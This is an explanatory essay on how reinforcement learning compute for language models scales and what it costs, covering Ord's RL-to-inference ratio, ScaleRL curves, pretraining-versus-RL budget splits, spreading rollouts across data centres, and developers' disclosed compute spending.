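When OpenAI launched o1 in September 2024, it published a chart that explains much of why labs have kept raising their RL budgets. The chart plots o1's score on the AIME mathematics competition against RL compute on a logarithmic axis, where each step multiplies the compute by the same factor. The points lie close to a straight line. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates from the chart that the score rises from about 33% to 66% over a hundredfold increase in compute, or roughly 16 points for every tenfold increase. OpenAI's later chart of o1 and o3 has nearly the same slope, with scores rising from about 26% to 88% over a ten-thousandfold increase.

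A line like this favors a lab that starts with a small RL budget, because going from $100,000 to $1 million adds 16 points, the same gain as going from $100 million to $1 billion. The line must eventually flatten, since no score can pass 100%. Ord interprets the straight part as the middle of an S-curve, which rises slowly at first, then faster, and then levels off.

### Training more or thinking longer

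OpenAI published another chart beside the first, showing how o1's score depends on the compute it uses while answering, mostly to write a longer chain of reasoning. A hundredfold increase in this compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points for each tenfold increase. That is about twice as steep as the RL line, and Ord bases his argument on this ratio. If RL compute has half the slope, it needs twice as many tenfold increases to produce the same gain. Ten times as much RL compute then raises the score about as much as using three times as much compute while answering (the square root of 10 is 3.2), and raising a score from 20% to 80% by RL alone takes about 10,000 times the RL compute.

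Ord checked the ratio on later models. OpenAI used ten times as much RL compute to train o3 as o1, and o3 matched o1's scores with about a third of the tokens, as the ratio predicts. GPT-5 matched o3's scores on a software benchmark and a science benchmark, also with about a third of the tokens. This is weak evidence for the ratio, because Ord had no figure for GPT-5's RL compute and could only note that a tenfold increase over o3 would fit.

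Ord then estimates how much RL compute it would take to match the jump from one GPT generation to the next, each of which used about 100 times the pretraining compute of the last. Two earlier studies, one of them on board games, had estimated that 100 times the training compute is worth about 1,000 times as much thinking, or three tenfold increases. RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as thinking does for the same gain, so matching the jump would take a millionfold increase in RL compute. Ord calculates that a run with that increase over Grok 4 would use five years of the world's electricity production. The estimate combines two rough conversion rates, so small errors in either matter a lot. If the RL line were as steep as the thinking line, for example, the increase would be a thousandfold.

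These returns look poor, but the early increases cost labs almost nothing because RL started from such a small base. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase in RL compute multiplies total training compute by 5.5. Ord wrote in November 2025 that labs might get another jump or two in reasoning ability from RL, and that cheap growth would then be over.

Whether a tenfold increase in RL is worth paying for also depends on how much people use the model. A lab that has spent $10 million on RL can spend another $90 million to bring the total to ten times as much. By Ord's ratio, it could get a similar gain by letting the model think three times as long, which adds twice the original cost of serving it to customers. The extra RL is therefore cheaper if the original serving cost over the model's lifetime is more than $45 million. A company with many millions of users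 easily exceeds that, but a university group that only runs its model on benchmarks would usually do better to let it think longer.

### How solid is the 10,000?

In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, Epoch AI agrees that longer thinking is often cheaper when it can solve the task at all. But it treats the 10,000 figure "with a grain of salt", because the slopes come from a few points on charts that OpenAI released with little detail. OpenAI also had little reason to economise on RL compute at the time of o1 and o3, when RL was a small part of the total cost, and developers have probably found better methods and tasks since. Epoch AI cites published experiments in which one method had more than twice the slope of GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for R1, though at much smaller scales than OpenAI's.

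Epoch AI's other objection is that the cost of reaching a given capability falls fast, so customers and labs may not bear the cost of all that thinking for as long as Ord expects. Epoch AI also notes, largely in agreement with Ord, that RL lets models do tasks they could not have done before with any amount of thinking, mostly by making longer outputs useful. More thinking cannot replace RL on those tasks, so there is no exchange rate between the two. Ord's ratio comes mainly from competition mathematics, where early versions of o1 could already solve a fair share of the problems, so it may understate what labs get from RL on long software tasks.

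Part of the shallow slope may reflect longer rollouts. R1-Zero's responses grew longer during training. If length grows in proportion to the number of steps, total compute grows with the square of that number, so a hundredfold increase in compute allows only ten times as many steps. A lab could keep rollouts at a fixed length and run more steps with the same compute, but this might reduce final performance.

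The 10,000 figure is therefore best read as a measurement of two OpenAI models on one kind of test. There is stronger evidence for the general pattern that each gain of the same size requires multiplying compute, since this remains true with better methods.

### ScaleRL and the ceiling

The first large systematic study of these curves, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), came from a group working largely at Meta. It used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips. Even at $2 an hour, a low price for that chip, this comes to $800,000, nearly three times what DeepSeek spent on RL for R1. The largest run used 100,000 GPU-hours, about as many as R1-Zero took, on a model with only 8 billion parameters.

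They fitted each run with an S-curve:

```
score = start + (ceiling − start) ÷ (1 + (midpoint ÷ compute)^B)
```

"Start" is the score before RL, and "ceiling" is the score the model would approach with unlimited compute. "Midpoint" is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain. B sets how steeply the score rises. Going from 10% to 90% of the possible gain takes nine times the compute at B = 2 and 81 times at B = 1.

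To test the formula, Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the largest run and predicted the rest. The actual scores followed the prediction closely. The researchers repeated the test on Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, fitting the formula to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and predicting scores up to 45,000. The scores are average pass rates on 1,000 problems that they held back from their set of 53,000 mathematics problems, so the curves describe performance on problems very similar to those used in training. Scores on the AIME also rose.

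The group also tested different training designs, mostly in runs of up to 16,000 GPU-hours, and combined the best options in a recipe called ScaleRL. Some choices changed the performance ceiling, while others mainly changed how fast the model approached it.

| Choice | Effect on the ceiling | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model (Scout instead of the 8-billion-parameter one) | Much higher | Passed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of its RL compute |
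| Longer rollouts (32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) | Higher | Slower at first |
| More rollouts in each update | Higher | Slower at first |
| More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer | 0.61 instead of 0.52 | Little or no gain |
| CISPO instead of DAPO (formulas for turning scores into weight changes) | Higher in early tests, similar within ScaleRL | Faster |
| Streaming rollouts to the trainer instead of working in batches | Similar | Much faster |
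| Different ways of scaling the advantages | Similar | Similar |
| 8 to 32 rollouts per problem, with the total fixed | Similar | Similar |

The findings about ceilings are less firm than those about speed. Most versions of the finished recipe with one choice undone reached about the same ceiling, within or near the 0.02 margin measured between identical runs, but they differed in speed. B was 2.01 with CISPO and 1.77 with DAPO. By the formula, going from 10% to 90% of the possible gain therefore takes about nine times the compute with CISPO and about twelve times with DAPO. More precise arithmetic made little difference to the small model within ScaleRL, but it helped Scout.

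Cheap improvements matter most to a developer short of money. Longer rollouts and larger models raise the ceiling but make each rollout more expensive. Better arithmetic or a different formula costs very little, and anyone who reads the paper can copy it. Finding such improvements is expensive, though, because several methods that led at small budgets fell behind in longer runs. A group that can afford only short trials may therefore choose the wrong one. Khatri and colleagues say that this dependence on large experiments sidelines most academic researchers.

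Their formula can predict from shorter runs, but only over modest distances. In the tests with Scout it extrapolated by a factor of less than three, and in the others by a factor of two. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-curve with a straight line on a logarithmic scale and finds that both fit the observed range almost perfectly. Predictions to twice the compute were reliable in mathematics, but varied more for coding and planning. The levelling-off usually appears only late in training, beyond what most developers with limited compute can reach. If a line and an S-curve fit the early data equally well, developers can't learn much from that data about where the ceiling is.

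These results also seem to conflict with OpenAI's. A ScaleRL curve with B near 2 makes most of its gains within one tenfold increase in compute, whereas the o1 and o3 scores kept rising over four tenfold increases. This is probably because the formula describes one model training on a fixed set of problems. A lab that keeps adding harder tasks and allowing longer rollouts can move to a new curve before the old one flattens. If so, the extra spending pays for new tasks and longer attempts as well as more training steps, and a developer who buys only GPU-hours will reach the curve's ceiling sooner.

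### How to divide a budget between the two stages

Khatri and colleagues held the pretrained model fixed, but a lab deciding what to spend money on also needs to know whether longer pretraining would help more. Testing this with full-sized language models would require many expensive runs, so *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used chess.

They pretrained small language models on up to 54 billion tokens of human games from the website Lichess, with each move written as four tokens. They then fine-tuned the models on examples of reasoning, in which a model writes out several possible continuations before choosing a move. In the RL stage the models attempted chess puzzles and scored 1 only if every move was right. The group used models of 20 million to 680 million parameters for the main RL experiments, and started RL from checkpoints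 saved at different points in pretraining. That gave 36 combinations of model size and pretraining length, from which they derived a joint scaling law:

```
score after RL = f(pretraining loss)
               + g(model size, pretraining tokens) × log10(RL compute ÷ 1e20)
```

Here f is the score after 1e20 FLOP of RL, and it rises as pretraining loss falls. The function g is the points gained from each tenfold increase in RL compute. It grows with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens and, less strongly, with the logarithm of model size. Better pretraining therefore raises the score at a given amount of RL compute and increases the gain from further RL.

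The best split of compute shifts from pretraining toward RL as the budget grows. With little compute, a model gains most from pretraining, because RL can't improve it much if it almost never finds the right moves. As the returns from pretraining start to diminish, a larger RL share works better. Among the best results for the 20-million-parameter model, RL's share rose from 5% to 32% as compute increased. The joint law gives a best RL share of about 20% at the budget where 50 million parameters is the best model size, and about 28% where 680 million is.

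These shares are in FLOP, and RL's share of GPU-hours is larger. At the utilisation rates used earlier to price a run of 1e26 FLOP (30% for pretraining and 10% for RL), using 28% of the FLOP for RL takes about 54% of the GPU-hours. So a lab that uses half its chip time for RL is not necessarily using too much. The match with the even split suggested for Grok 4 is probably a coincidence, because a small chess model is so different from Grok.

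The finding may not hold for frontier language models. Shen and colleagues considered total budgets of up to 1e21 FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the 1e26 used as a threshold for frontier models. Even within that range, their predictions were less accurate for the largest model size. When they left out all runs of one size and predicted them from the others, the typical error was 0.013 to 0.017 for the three smaller sizes and 0.048 for the largest. Chess also has exact answers and a vocabulary of only 81 tokens. Shen and colleagues warn against using their numbers as predictions for language models, and say that the trend towards more RL may behave differently at larger scale.

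They also ran one check outside chess, training a 1-billion-parameter language model on mathematical text and starting RL from 14 checkpoints between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens. As in chess, checkpoints with lower pretraining loss scored higher after RL, and those with longer pretraining improved faster. This supports the two relationships in the law, but the check did not cover how best to divide a budget. The direction of the chess result is plausible for large models, but the percentages can't be applied to them. Even in chess, the exact share matters little, because a fairly wide range of divisions around the best one gives almost the same score.

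In the chess experiments, much of the gain from RL was in reliability, but some of it was new ability. RL made models much more likely to solve a puzzle on the first try, but for the larger ones it barely changed the chance of finding a solution in 16 tries. More pretraining often raised that chance more than RL did. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three, and sometimes strengthened a wrong move that the model already preferred.

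### Equal pretraining, rising scores

Kaplan's article on pretraining loss can show whether the effect is large in commercial models, which chess experiments can't. He compares three Anthropic models whose capability rose from one to the next while their loss stayed nearly the same. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the article, lists scores for these models and several OpenAI models on AECI, an index of overall capability. Anthropic and OpenAI each measure loss on their own code, so the loss figures are comparable only within each company.

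| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly equal | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly equal | 140 |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The Sonnet models gained 10 points with almost no change in pretraining loss. OpenAI's models gained 22 points between GPT-4o and o3, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to RL. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI did not train as a reasoning model, had clearly better pretraining than o3 but scored 12 points lower. A lab looking at these numbers in early 2025 had good reason to spend any additional money on RL.

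But the seven-point rise on the index from Claude 3.6 Sonnet to 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model, almost certainly includes some benefit from longer thinking, which customers pay for separately. Ord compared the two models on a mathematics benchmark and found that, at the same answer length, 3.6 scored only slightly below the trend line for 3.7. Most of 3.7's advantage came from writing about 30 times as many tokens. RL made those tokens useful, so it deserves part of the credit for that advantage.

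Industry-wide evidence has the same problem. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capability index has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. One of the four measures it examined showed no acceleration. Within the same few months, labs scaled up RL, began training models to write out their reasoning, and used more compute to generate answers, so Epoch AI can't separate the effects.

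Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how fast open-weight models improve when pretraining quality is held constant, as measured by perplexity, which is another way of expressing pretraining loss. Reasoning models with equally good pretraining improved about 52% as fast as the best open-weight models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. RL probably accounts for a large part of that improvement, but better fine-tuning data and longer thinking also contribute. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed labs.

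### What limits further growth

RL compute can't grow faster than total compute for long. Epoch AI's forecast assumes fourfold growth a year, which means a tenfold increase about every 20 months. By Ord's ratio, that growth alone would give a lab the equivalent of three times as much thinking every 20 months. Any faster improvement has to come from better methods, tasks or pretraining.

Tasks also become less useful for training once the model can reliably solve them. Khatri and colleagues got better results by permanently dropping problems that the model solved at least 90% of the time. Their largest run lasted 7,400 steps and must have gone through its 52,000 training problems at least six times on average. Supplying enough tasks becomes harder at frontier scale. R1-Zero used 32 questions in each of its 10,400 steps, or about 333,000 in all, counting repeats. At that rate, a thousand times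 as many steps would take 333 million, while Reflection AI had nearly one million tasks for Beam.

A lab can stretch its supply of tasks by using longer rollouts, repeating tasks, or making more attempts at each one. Varying the number of attempts from 8 to 32 made little difference in the ScaleRL experiments, so doing this in moderation looks harmless. None of these methods helps once the model has mastered a task. New RL tasks are harder to produce than more pretraining text because they need a reliable way to score the result. When RL compute was cheap, it made sense to add compute before adding tasks. Now that a tenfold increase in compute can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, labs have a stronger reason to spend on tasks. Better tasks may also make the returns to compute diminish less steeply than they did for o1.

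The remaining limit is that pretraining has become a better investment again. Ord assumed that pretraining had stalled, which OpenAI's data now contradict. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the company's pretraining loss figures going back to GPT-3.5, and *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) interprets them as clear evidence of continued progress. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. At the newer rate, OpenAI would cover the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 in about two months. The loss figures don't show how much of the acceleration came from higher spending and how much from better methods.

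If the chess law holds even roughly for large models, a lab that improves its pretraining also gets more from each dollar of RL. Labs can therefore make progress without continually multiplying RL compute, although a lab that neglected RL altogether would give up a great deal. Regulation or voluntary agreements could change the balance between pretraining and RL. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that labs adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Kaplan objects that pretraining loss does not measure what RL adds, and that such a limit would push developers towards more RL.

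## Which parts of the run can be spread across sites, and what that saves

Only the trainer in an RL run needs very fast links between its chips. The machines that generate rollouts, run the software a model uses during a task, or score the results can be at other sites.

*INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes a run by the start-up Prime Intellect. The trainer used 16 machines with eight chips each, connected by a network carrying 400 gigabits per second. The rollout machines did not need such a fast network. The team first ran them as one coordinated system, but adding machines soon stopped helping. It then made each machine an independent server, and output rose in proportion to the number of machines.

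### How much data has to travel

The rollout machines send very little data back to the trainer. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025), which describes an earlier Prime Intellect run, used 4,096 rollouts per round. At 10,000 tokens each and about 4 bytes per token, that is roughly 160 megabytes of text. But every site needs a fresh copy of the weights, which came to 62 gigabytes for the run's 32-billion-parameter model. Almost all the traffic therefore flows outwards from the trainer.

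Larger models make this worse. Developers commonly store each weight in 2 bytes, so for a model with 100 billion parameters:

```
100 billion parameters × 2 bytes = 200 gigabytes = 1,600 gigabits
1,600 gigabits ÷ 1 gigabit per second = 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes
```

*AuroraRL* (Ruan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) puts typical links between regions or cloud providers at 1 to 10 gigabits per second. At the top speed, the transfer takes under three minutes.

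Whether a 27-minute weight transfer is a problem depends on how long the rollouts take. A training step for the 106-billion-parameter INTELLECT-3 took about 25 minutes, so sending the full weights over a 1-gigabit link would have taken longer than the step. But a million-token rollout takes more than five hours, so the same transfer would hardly matter. The longer tasks that make RL so much more expensive therefore also make it easier to spread across sites.

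### Training on slightly old rollouts

Reflection AI's run for Beam used asynchronous training, in which the rollout machines keep generating samples with slightly old weights while the trainer computes new weights and sends them over.

In INTELLECT-2, sending the weights took 14 minutes on average. In the main run, the rollout machines then needed 29 minutes to produce enough rollouts for a batch, and the trainer needed 21 minutes to process it. These stages would have taken over an hour per round if run one after another. Jaghouar and colleagues let the rollouts lag two rounds behind, so the stages overlapped and the trainer was rarely idle.

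The evidence on how much this lag harms training is mixed. Before the run, Jaghouar and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with lags of up to four steps, and its rewards rose as fast as with no lag. Ruan and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 800 steps and then tested it on separate problems. Its AIME score was 72.8% with a lag of one step, 67.4% with two and 63.0% with four. On a set of 500 easier problems, the longer lags lowered its score by only about 1.5 points. The ten-point drop on the AIME may overstate the harm, because the test has only 30 questions and Ruan and colleagues' system, AuroraRL, competes with systems that rely on longer lags.

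Lag is also measured differently in different systems. Each round of INTELLECT-2 updated the weights eight times, so a lag of two rounds is about 16 updates. INTELLECT-3 accepted rollouts written across as many as eight versions of the model, and its scores were still rising when the run ended. It relied on a correction that ignores any token whose probability has changed too much between the version that wrote it and the version being trained.

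*GEPO* (Zhang, Zheng et al., 2025) tested much longer delays. Its system, HeteroRL, had one training machine and four rollout machines, with simulated delays of up to 1,800 seconds, or 64 updates. Training on old rollouts normally involves weighting each one by its probability under the new model divided by its probability under the old one. If a rollout has a probability of 0.02 under the new model and 0.0001 under the old one, its weight is 200, and it can dominate the update.

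GEPO divides by an average of the old probabilities of the group of responses to the same question, with likelier responses counting for more. If the group's only other response had an old probability of 0.01, the average is about 0.0099 and the weight falls from 200 to 2. This introduces a small bias but makes the updates far steadier.

The table gives an 8-billion-parameter model's average scores on four sets of math problems. The model scored 54.1 before RL. GSPO is a later variant of GRPO that weights whole responses instead of individual tokens.

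| Method | No delay | Long delay, best score | Long delay, last score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 61.8 | 56.6 | 55.8 |
| GSPO | 60.5 | 58.4 | 46.4 |
| GEPO | 65.0 | 62.6 | 60.8 |

With delay, GEPO lost about a fifth of its gain from RL, which fell from 10.9 points to 8.5. GRPO lost about two thirds of its gain. Zhang and colleagues describe GEPO's loss as about 3%, but that is a share of the whole score, much of which the model had before training began. Some of the difference between the delayed and undelayed runs may come from a penalty for drifting away from the original model, which Zhang and colleagues used only in the delayed runs.

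Very old rollouts are therefore still usable with the right method, but the model learns less from them. The developer then either gets a lower final score or needs more rollouts.

### Sending only the weights that changed

A better solution is to send less data. Ruan and colleagues compared each version of several models with the next and found that one RL step changes only about 1% to 3% of the stored weights. The figure was 0.96% for Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and 1.85% for the largest model they measured, which has 72 billion parameters.

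So few weights change at each step because of rounding. The usual 2-byte format keeps only two or three significant digits. For weights near 0.02, neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart, while an RL step at a typical learning rate moves a weight by roughly 0.000001. Only about one weight in 120 therefore crosses to the next storable value in any step, close to the measured 1%. The trainer keeps a more precise copy of the weights, so the small movements still add up over many steps. Pretraining uses learning rates about a hundred times higher, so many more weights change at each step.

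AuroraRL sends a list of the changed weights and their positions. It saves more space by recording the gaps between positions, since most gaps fit in a single byte. For Qwen3-8B, this reduces the file from 15.6 gigabytes to 202 megabytes. Splitting the file across several parallel connections cut the transfer between the US and Canada to 2.9 seconds. The receiving machines end up with exactly the same weights as if they had downloaded the full model.

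If the data sent for a 100-billion-parameter model shrank by the same factor, the 27-minute transfer would take about 20 seconds, or perhaps 40 if 2% of the model's weights changed.

Ruan and colleagues tested AuroraRL on models of 4 to 14 billion parameters, with the trainer in the US and the rollout machines in Canada. It was 2.4 to 9.5 times as fast as sending all the weights each time. It came within 1.3% to 8.9% of the speed they estimated for a single data centre, which they calculated by replacing the transfer time in their own runs with that of a fast network. Spreading four rollout machines over four countries instead of one reduced throughput by 14%, while the system that sent all the weights slowed almost sixfold.

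These experiments were small, using at most 18 chips, and did not include the very large mixture-of-experts models that leading developers train. But other groups have adopted the idea. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) gives the same explanation for the sparsity and reports cutting the data sent by a factor of more than 100 in a live run over the public internet. *AReaL-DTE* (2026) and *NeMo-DCR* (2026) describe similar systems, and the one in *NeMo-DCR* is for models with a trillion parameters.

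The same trick can help split the trainer across sites. The DiLoCo method lets several trainers work separately and combine their changes every few steps. In one test with eight steps between exchanges, sending only the changes large enough to matter reduced each trainer's message from 30.5 gigabytes to 1.77, which takes 14 seconds to send at 1 gigabit per second. This could eventually remove the need for any single large site, but it would save less than spreading out the rollouts because the trainer usually accounts for a small part of the machine time.

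### Using different chips for different jobs

A developer who doesn't need every chip in one cluster can also use a different type of chip for each job. *AREAL-HEX* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) combined two types of Nvidia chip. The H800 does arithmetic about five times as fast as the H20, but the H20 reads its memory twice as fast and costs about a third as much to rent, at $1.85 an hour against $5.28. Since memory speed limits rollouts and arithmetic speed limits training, at these prices the H20 was 2.7 times cheaper per token for rollouts and the H800 was 3.1 times cheaper for training.

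On models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, the mixture of chips delivered 1.31 to 1.50 times the throughput of an H800-only cluster with the same budget. Moving weights between the two groups of chips took 13.5% of the time, compared with 1.9% in the H800 cluster. The link between the groups carried 12 gigabits per second, faster than most connections between cities. A single data centre with both types of chip would provide the same saving, so spreading the work across sites helps here only if the developer can't find both types in one place.

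*HetRL* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) went further and let its scheduler place every part of the loop, including training, on any of 64 GPUs of three types, with simulated connections between regions in the US and Europe. It averaged 3.17 times the throughput of existing systems and reached 9.17 times in the best case. Those systems ran on the same scattered hardware, so the comparison measures the gain from better scheduling and doesn't show that scattered hardware is cheaper than a cluster. In the test with machines in two US regions, HetRL's throughput was only 1.11 to 1.27 times that of StreamRL, a system designed for two data centres.

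### INTELLECT-2 and INTELLECT-3

INTELLECT-2 is the best-documented attempt to train a model on machines contributed by outsiders. Prime Intellect ran the trainer itself and let anyone contribute machines to generate rollouts. According to its launch post, a computer with four RTX 3090s, gaming cards from 2020, was enough to take part.

Contributors to such an open system could cheat to save money by running a smaller model, cutting answers short or choosing easy questions. The contributor's software therefore assigned questions by a fixed formula and recorded a compact fingerprint of the model's internal calculations every 32 tokens. A trusted machine then ran the finished text through the real model and compared the fingerprints. This check is up to 100 times as fast as generating the text, and producing the fingerprints slowed generation by about 1%, so checking every rollout would add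 only around 2% to the cost of generation.

Jaghouar and colleagues give no chip count, but their timings allow a rough cost estimate. Each round took at least about 22 minutes, so the two weeks of training could fit at most about 900 rounds, or 3.7 million rollouts. At an assumed 10,000 tokens per rollout, that is 37 billion tokens. Training on them would take about 6,600 H100-hours at 30% utilisation, equivalent to about 20 chips running for the two weeks. Generating them would take about as many hours again at 10% utilisation. The total would be about 13,000 GPU-hours, or $26,000 at $2 an hour.

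The true cost was probably higher, since the system, like Olmo 3's, discarded groups of rollouts that gave no training signal. Jaghouar and colleagues report that rollouts used 4.5 times as much computation as training. If that ratio refers to arithmetic actually done, the contributors generated more than 13 tokens for each one used in training, and the cost rises to about $190,000. If it refers to the capacity of the chips, the cost was lower than that.

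The training improved the underlying model, QwQ-32B, only slightly. Its AIME score rose from 76.6 to 78.8, and its instruction-following score fell by about two points. QwQ had already been through extensive RL, which left less to gain. The run is good evidence that a training system spread across scattered machines works, but only weak evidence that it can produce a leading model.

For its next and much larger model, Prime Intellect went back to a single cluster.

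| | INTELLECT-2 | INTELLECT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 32 billion | 106 billion, 12 billion active |
| Machines | Central trainer and contributed rollout machines | 512 H200 chips in one cluster |
| Duration | Two weeks, several runs | Two months, including fine-tuning and experiments |
| GPU-hours | 13,000 to 95,000 (estimated) | Up to 737,000 |
| Cost at $2 an hour | $26,000 to $190,000 | Up to $1.5 million |

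The INTELLECT-3 total is calculated as if all 512 chips ran for the full two months. The RL stage used 480 of them, so each 25-minute step took 200 GPU-hours and cost about $400.

The size of the weights may explain the change. At the speed INTELLECT-2 achieved, sending INTELLECT-3's 212 gigabytes of weights would have taken 48 minutes, almost as long as two training steps. With AuroraRL's compression it would take well under a minute, but that system appeared only in 2026. A larger model also excludes more contributors, because each site must hold a complete copy. Four RTX 3090s have 96 gigabytes of memory, enough for a 32-billion-parameter model but less than half the size of INTELLECT-3's weights. A trillion-parameter model doesn't fit on a server with eight H100s even at 1 byte per weight.

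### What dispersal does to the bill

Spreading the rollouts over many sites can lower the price per GPU-hour, but delays, failures and checks increase the number of hours. The other quantities in the cost formula stay the same: the number of tasks, the number and length of attempts, and the arithmetic per token.

The price falls because providers charge extra for fast networks. Ruan and colleagues found that Hyperbolic, a rental company, charged $39 an hour for 16 H100s with fast links, 26% more than the $31 it charged without them. For the 8-billion-parameter model, their scattered set-up cost $15.88 an hour, compared with $19.92 for a single cluster. The scattered machines were about 4% slower but produced 1.21 times as many tokens per dollar.

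For the 14-billion-parameter model they report a factor of 1.59, but much of it comes from the provider renting out clusters only in blocks of eight chips. By their conversion, the scattered chips were worth about 12 H100s, so they priced the alternative at 16 H100s but assumed it would run only as fast as 12. If the developer could use the other four chips, the factor would fall to 1.19. The cost of rounding up to whole blocks is significant when renting a dozen chips but negligible when renting a thousand.

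| Comparison | Tokens per dollar, relative to a single cluster | Main source of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| AuroraRL, 8 billion parameters | 1.21 | No charge for fast links |
| AuroraRL, 14 billion parameters, as published | 1.59 | No charge for fast links, and no unused chips |
| The same, without the unused chips | 1.19 | No charge for fast links |
| AReaL-Hex, 1.5 to 14 billion parameters | 1.31 to 1.50 | A suitable chip for each job |

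The published gains from dispersal alone range from a factor of 1.2 to 1.6, and gains for a large run should be near the lower end. Better-matched chips could raise the total to around 1.8 if the two gains multiplied fully, but AuroraRL's set-up already mixed two types of chip, and none of these studies measured the combination.

Cutting costs by a factor of 1.2 would reduce the price of the main RL run for Reflection AI's Beam from $14 million to $11.7 million. A factor of 1.6 would reduce it to about $8.8 million. If frontier compute budgets grow fourfold a year, the smaller saving offsets about seven weeks of growth, and the larger about four months.

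A short run can save considerably more, because separate machines are available by the hour, while some providers rent fast clusters for a minimum of a week. A 48-hour experiment on such a cluster can cost 3.5 times as much as the hours it uses. Hourly rental therefore helps a university group testing an idea for two days, but not a developer whose run lasts a month.

Developers can also lower the price by renting interruptible machines, which the provider can take back at short notice. AuroraRL sets a time limit for each question and reassigns it to another machine if no answer arrives in time. When Ruan and colleagues lost one of four machines in a test, throughput dropped by about two thirds for one step and then recovered to what three machines could deliver. But they note that interruptible machines typically stay available for only a few hours. A million-token rollout would often not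 finish in that time, and the developer would lose the work unless the system had saved it along the way. The cheapest machines are therefore the least suited to the long tasks that dominate the newest and most expensive runs.

These factors leave out the effect of old rollouts on learning. That effect is probably small for AuroraRL, which keeps the lag to one step and matched the test scores of its uncompressed counterpart. It could be much larger on a slow network with delays like those in the GEPO experiments. For most developers, losing a fifth of the gain there would outweigh a 20% discount.

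### Large developers also spread their runs

Ruan and colleagues point out that Google trained Gemini across several data centres as early as 2023. That was before reasoning models, so most of the work was pretraining, which is harder to spread across sites than reinforcement learning. Google could do this because it owns fast private links between its data centres.

Cursor, the coding-tool company, has spread an RL run across regions, using a model about ten times the size of INTELLECT-3. According to Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2*, the company started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with 1.04 trillion parameters, continued its pretraining on a code-heavy mixture, and then applied large-scale RL. Ruan and colleagues report that the run used GPUs in three regions and ordinary processors in four, because no single region could hold the trainer, the rollout machines and hundreds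 of thousands of software environments. The run also kept going when some of its rollout machines and environments failed.

The newsletter machinelearningatscale adds that the company passed new weights to its inference provider through ordinary cloud storage. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes clusters in the US and Europe that rebuild each version of the weights from a shared chain of differences between versions, without a direct link to the trainer. At 2 bytes per weight, the full model would take 4.6 hours to send at 1 gigabit per second. With the compression that AuroraRL achieved on a much smaller model, it would take about three and a half minutes.

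*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor used the same training recipe for its next model, Composer 2.5. Ruan and colleagues say Cursor uses several regions because no single region has enough capacity. A company that can afford all the chips available in one region can use the same methods to rent more in another.

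## What smaller developers can pay, beside the leading labs

Spreading rollouts over many sites lowers the cost of a run by a factor of 1.2 to 1.6, while developers' budgets differ by factors of thousands. The best public figures come from MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending on research compute when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. This covers all computing used to build models, including experiments and failed runs, but not serving models to customers. Denain and Wu compare these filings with an earlier Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI. MiniMax also published the rental cost of one model's RL stage in *MiniMax-M1* (2025), and *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) collects the GPU-hours used in several academic runs.

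| Developer | Period | Total compute spending | Final run or RL stage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University group (DeepScaleR) | 2025 | Unpublished | About $4,500 for RL | *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* |
| Start-up (Reflection AI) | 2026 | Unpublished | $14 million for Beam's RL, at $2 an hour | *Beam Model Technical Report* |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million, research only | $32 million for all final runs; $534,700 for M1's RL | Denain and Wu; *MiniMax-M1* |
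| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million, research only | $27 million for all final runs | Denain and Wu |
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion, research only | $480 million for all final runs | Denain and Wu |
| Anthropic | July to September 2026 | Nearly $10 billion, including service to customers | Unpublished | You |

OpenAI spent 35 times as much as MiniMax on research compute and 23 times as much as Z.ai. The gap over the same period was probably wider, because the Chinese companies' figures cover periods that end later and OpenAI's spending was rising fast. OpenAI's final training runs alone cost more than three times as much as all of MiniMax's research compute.

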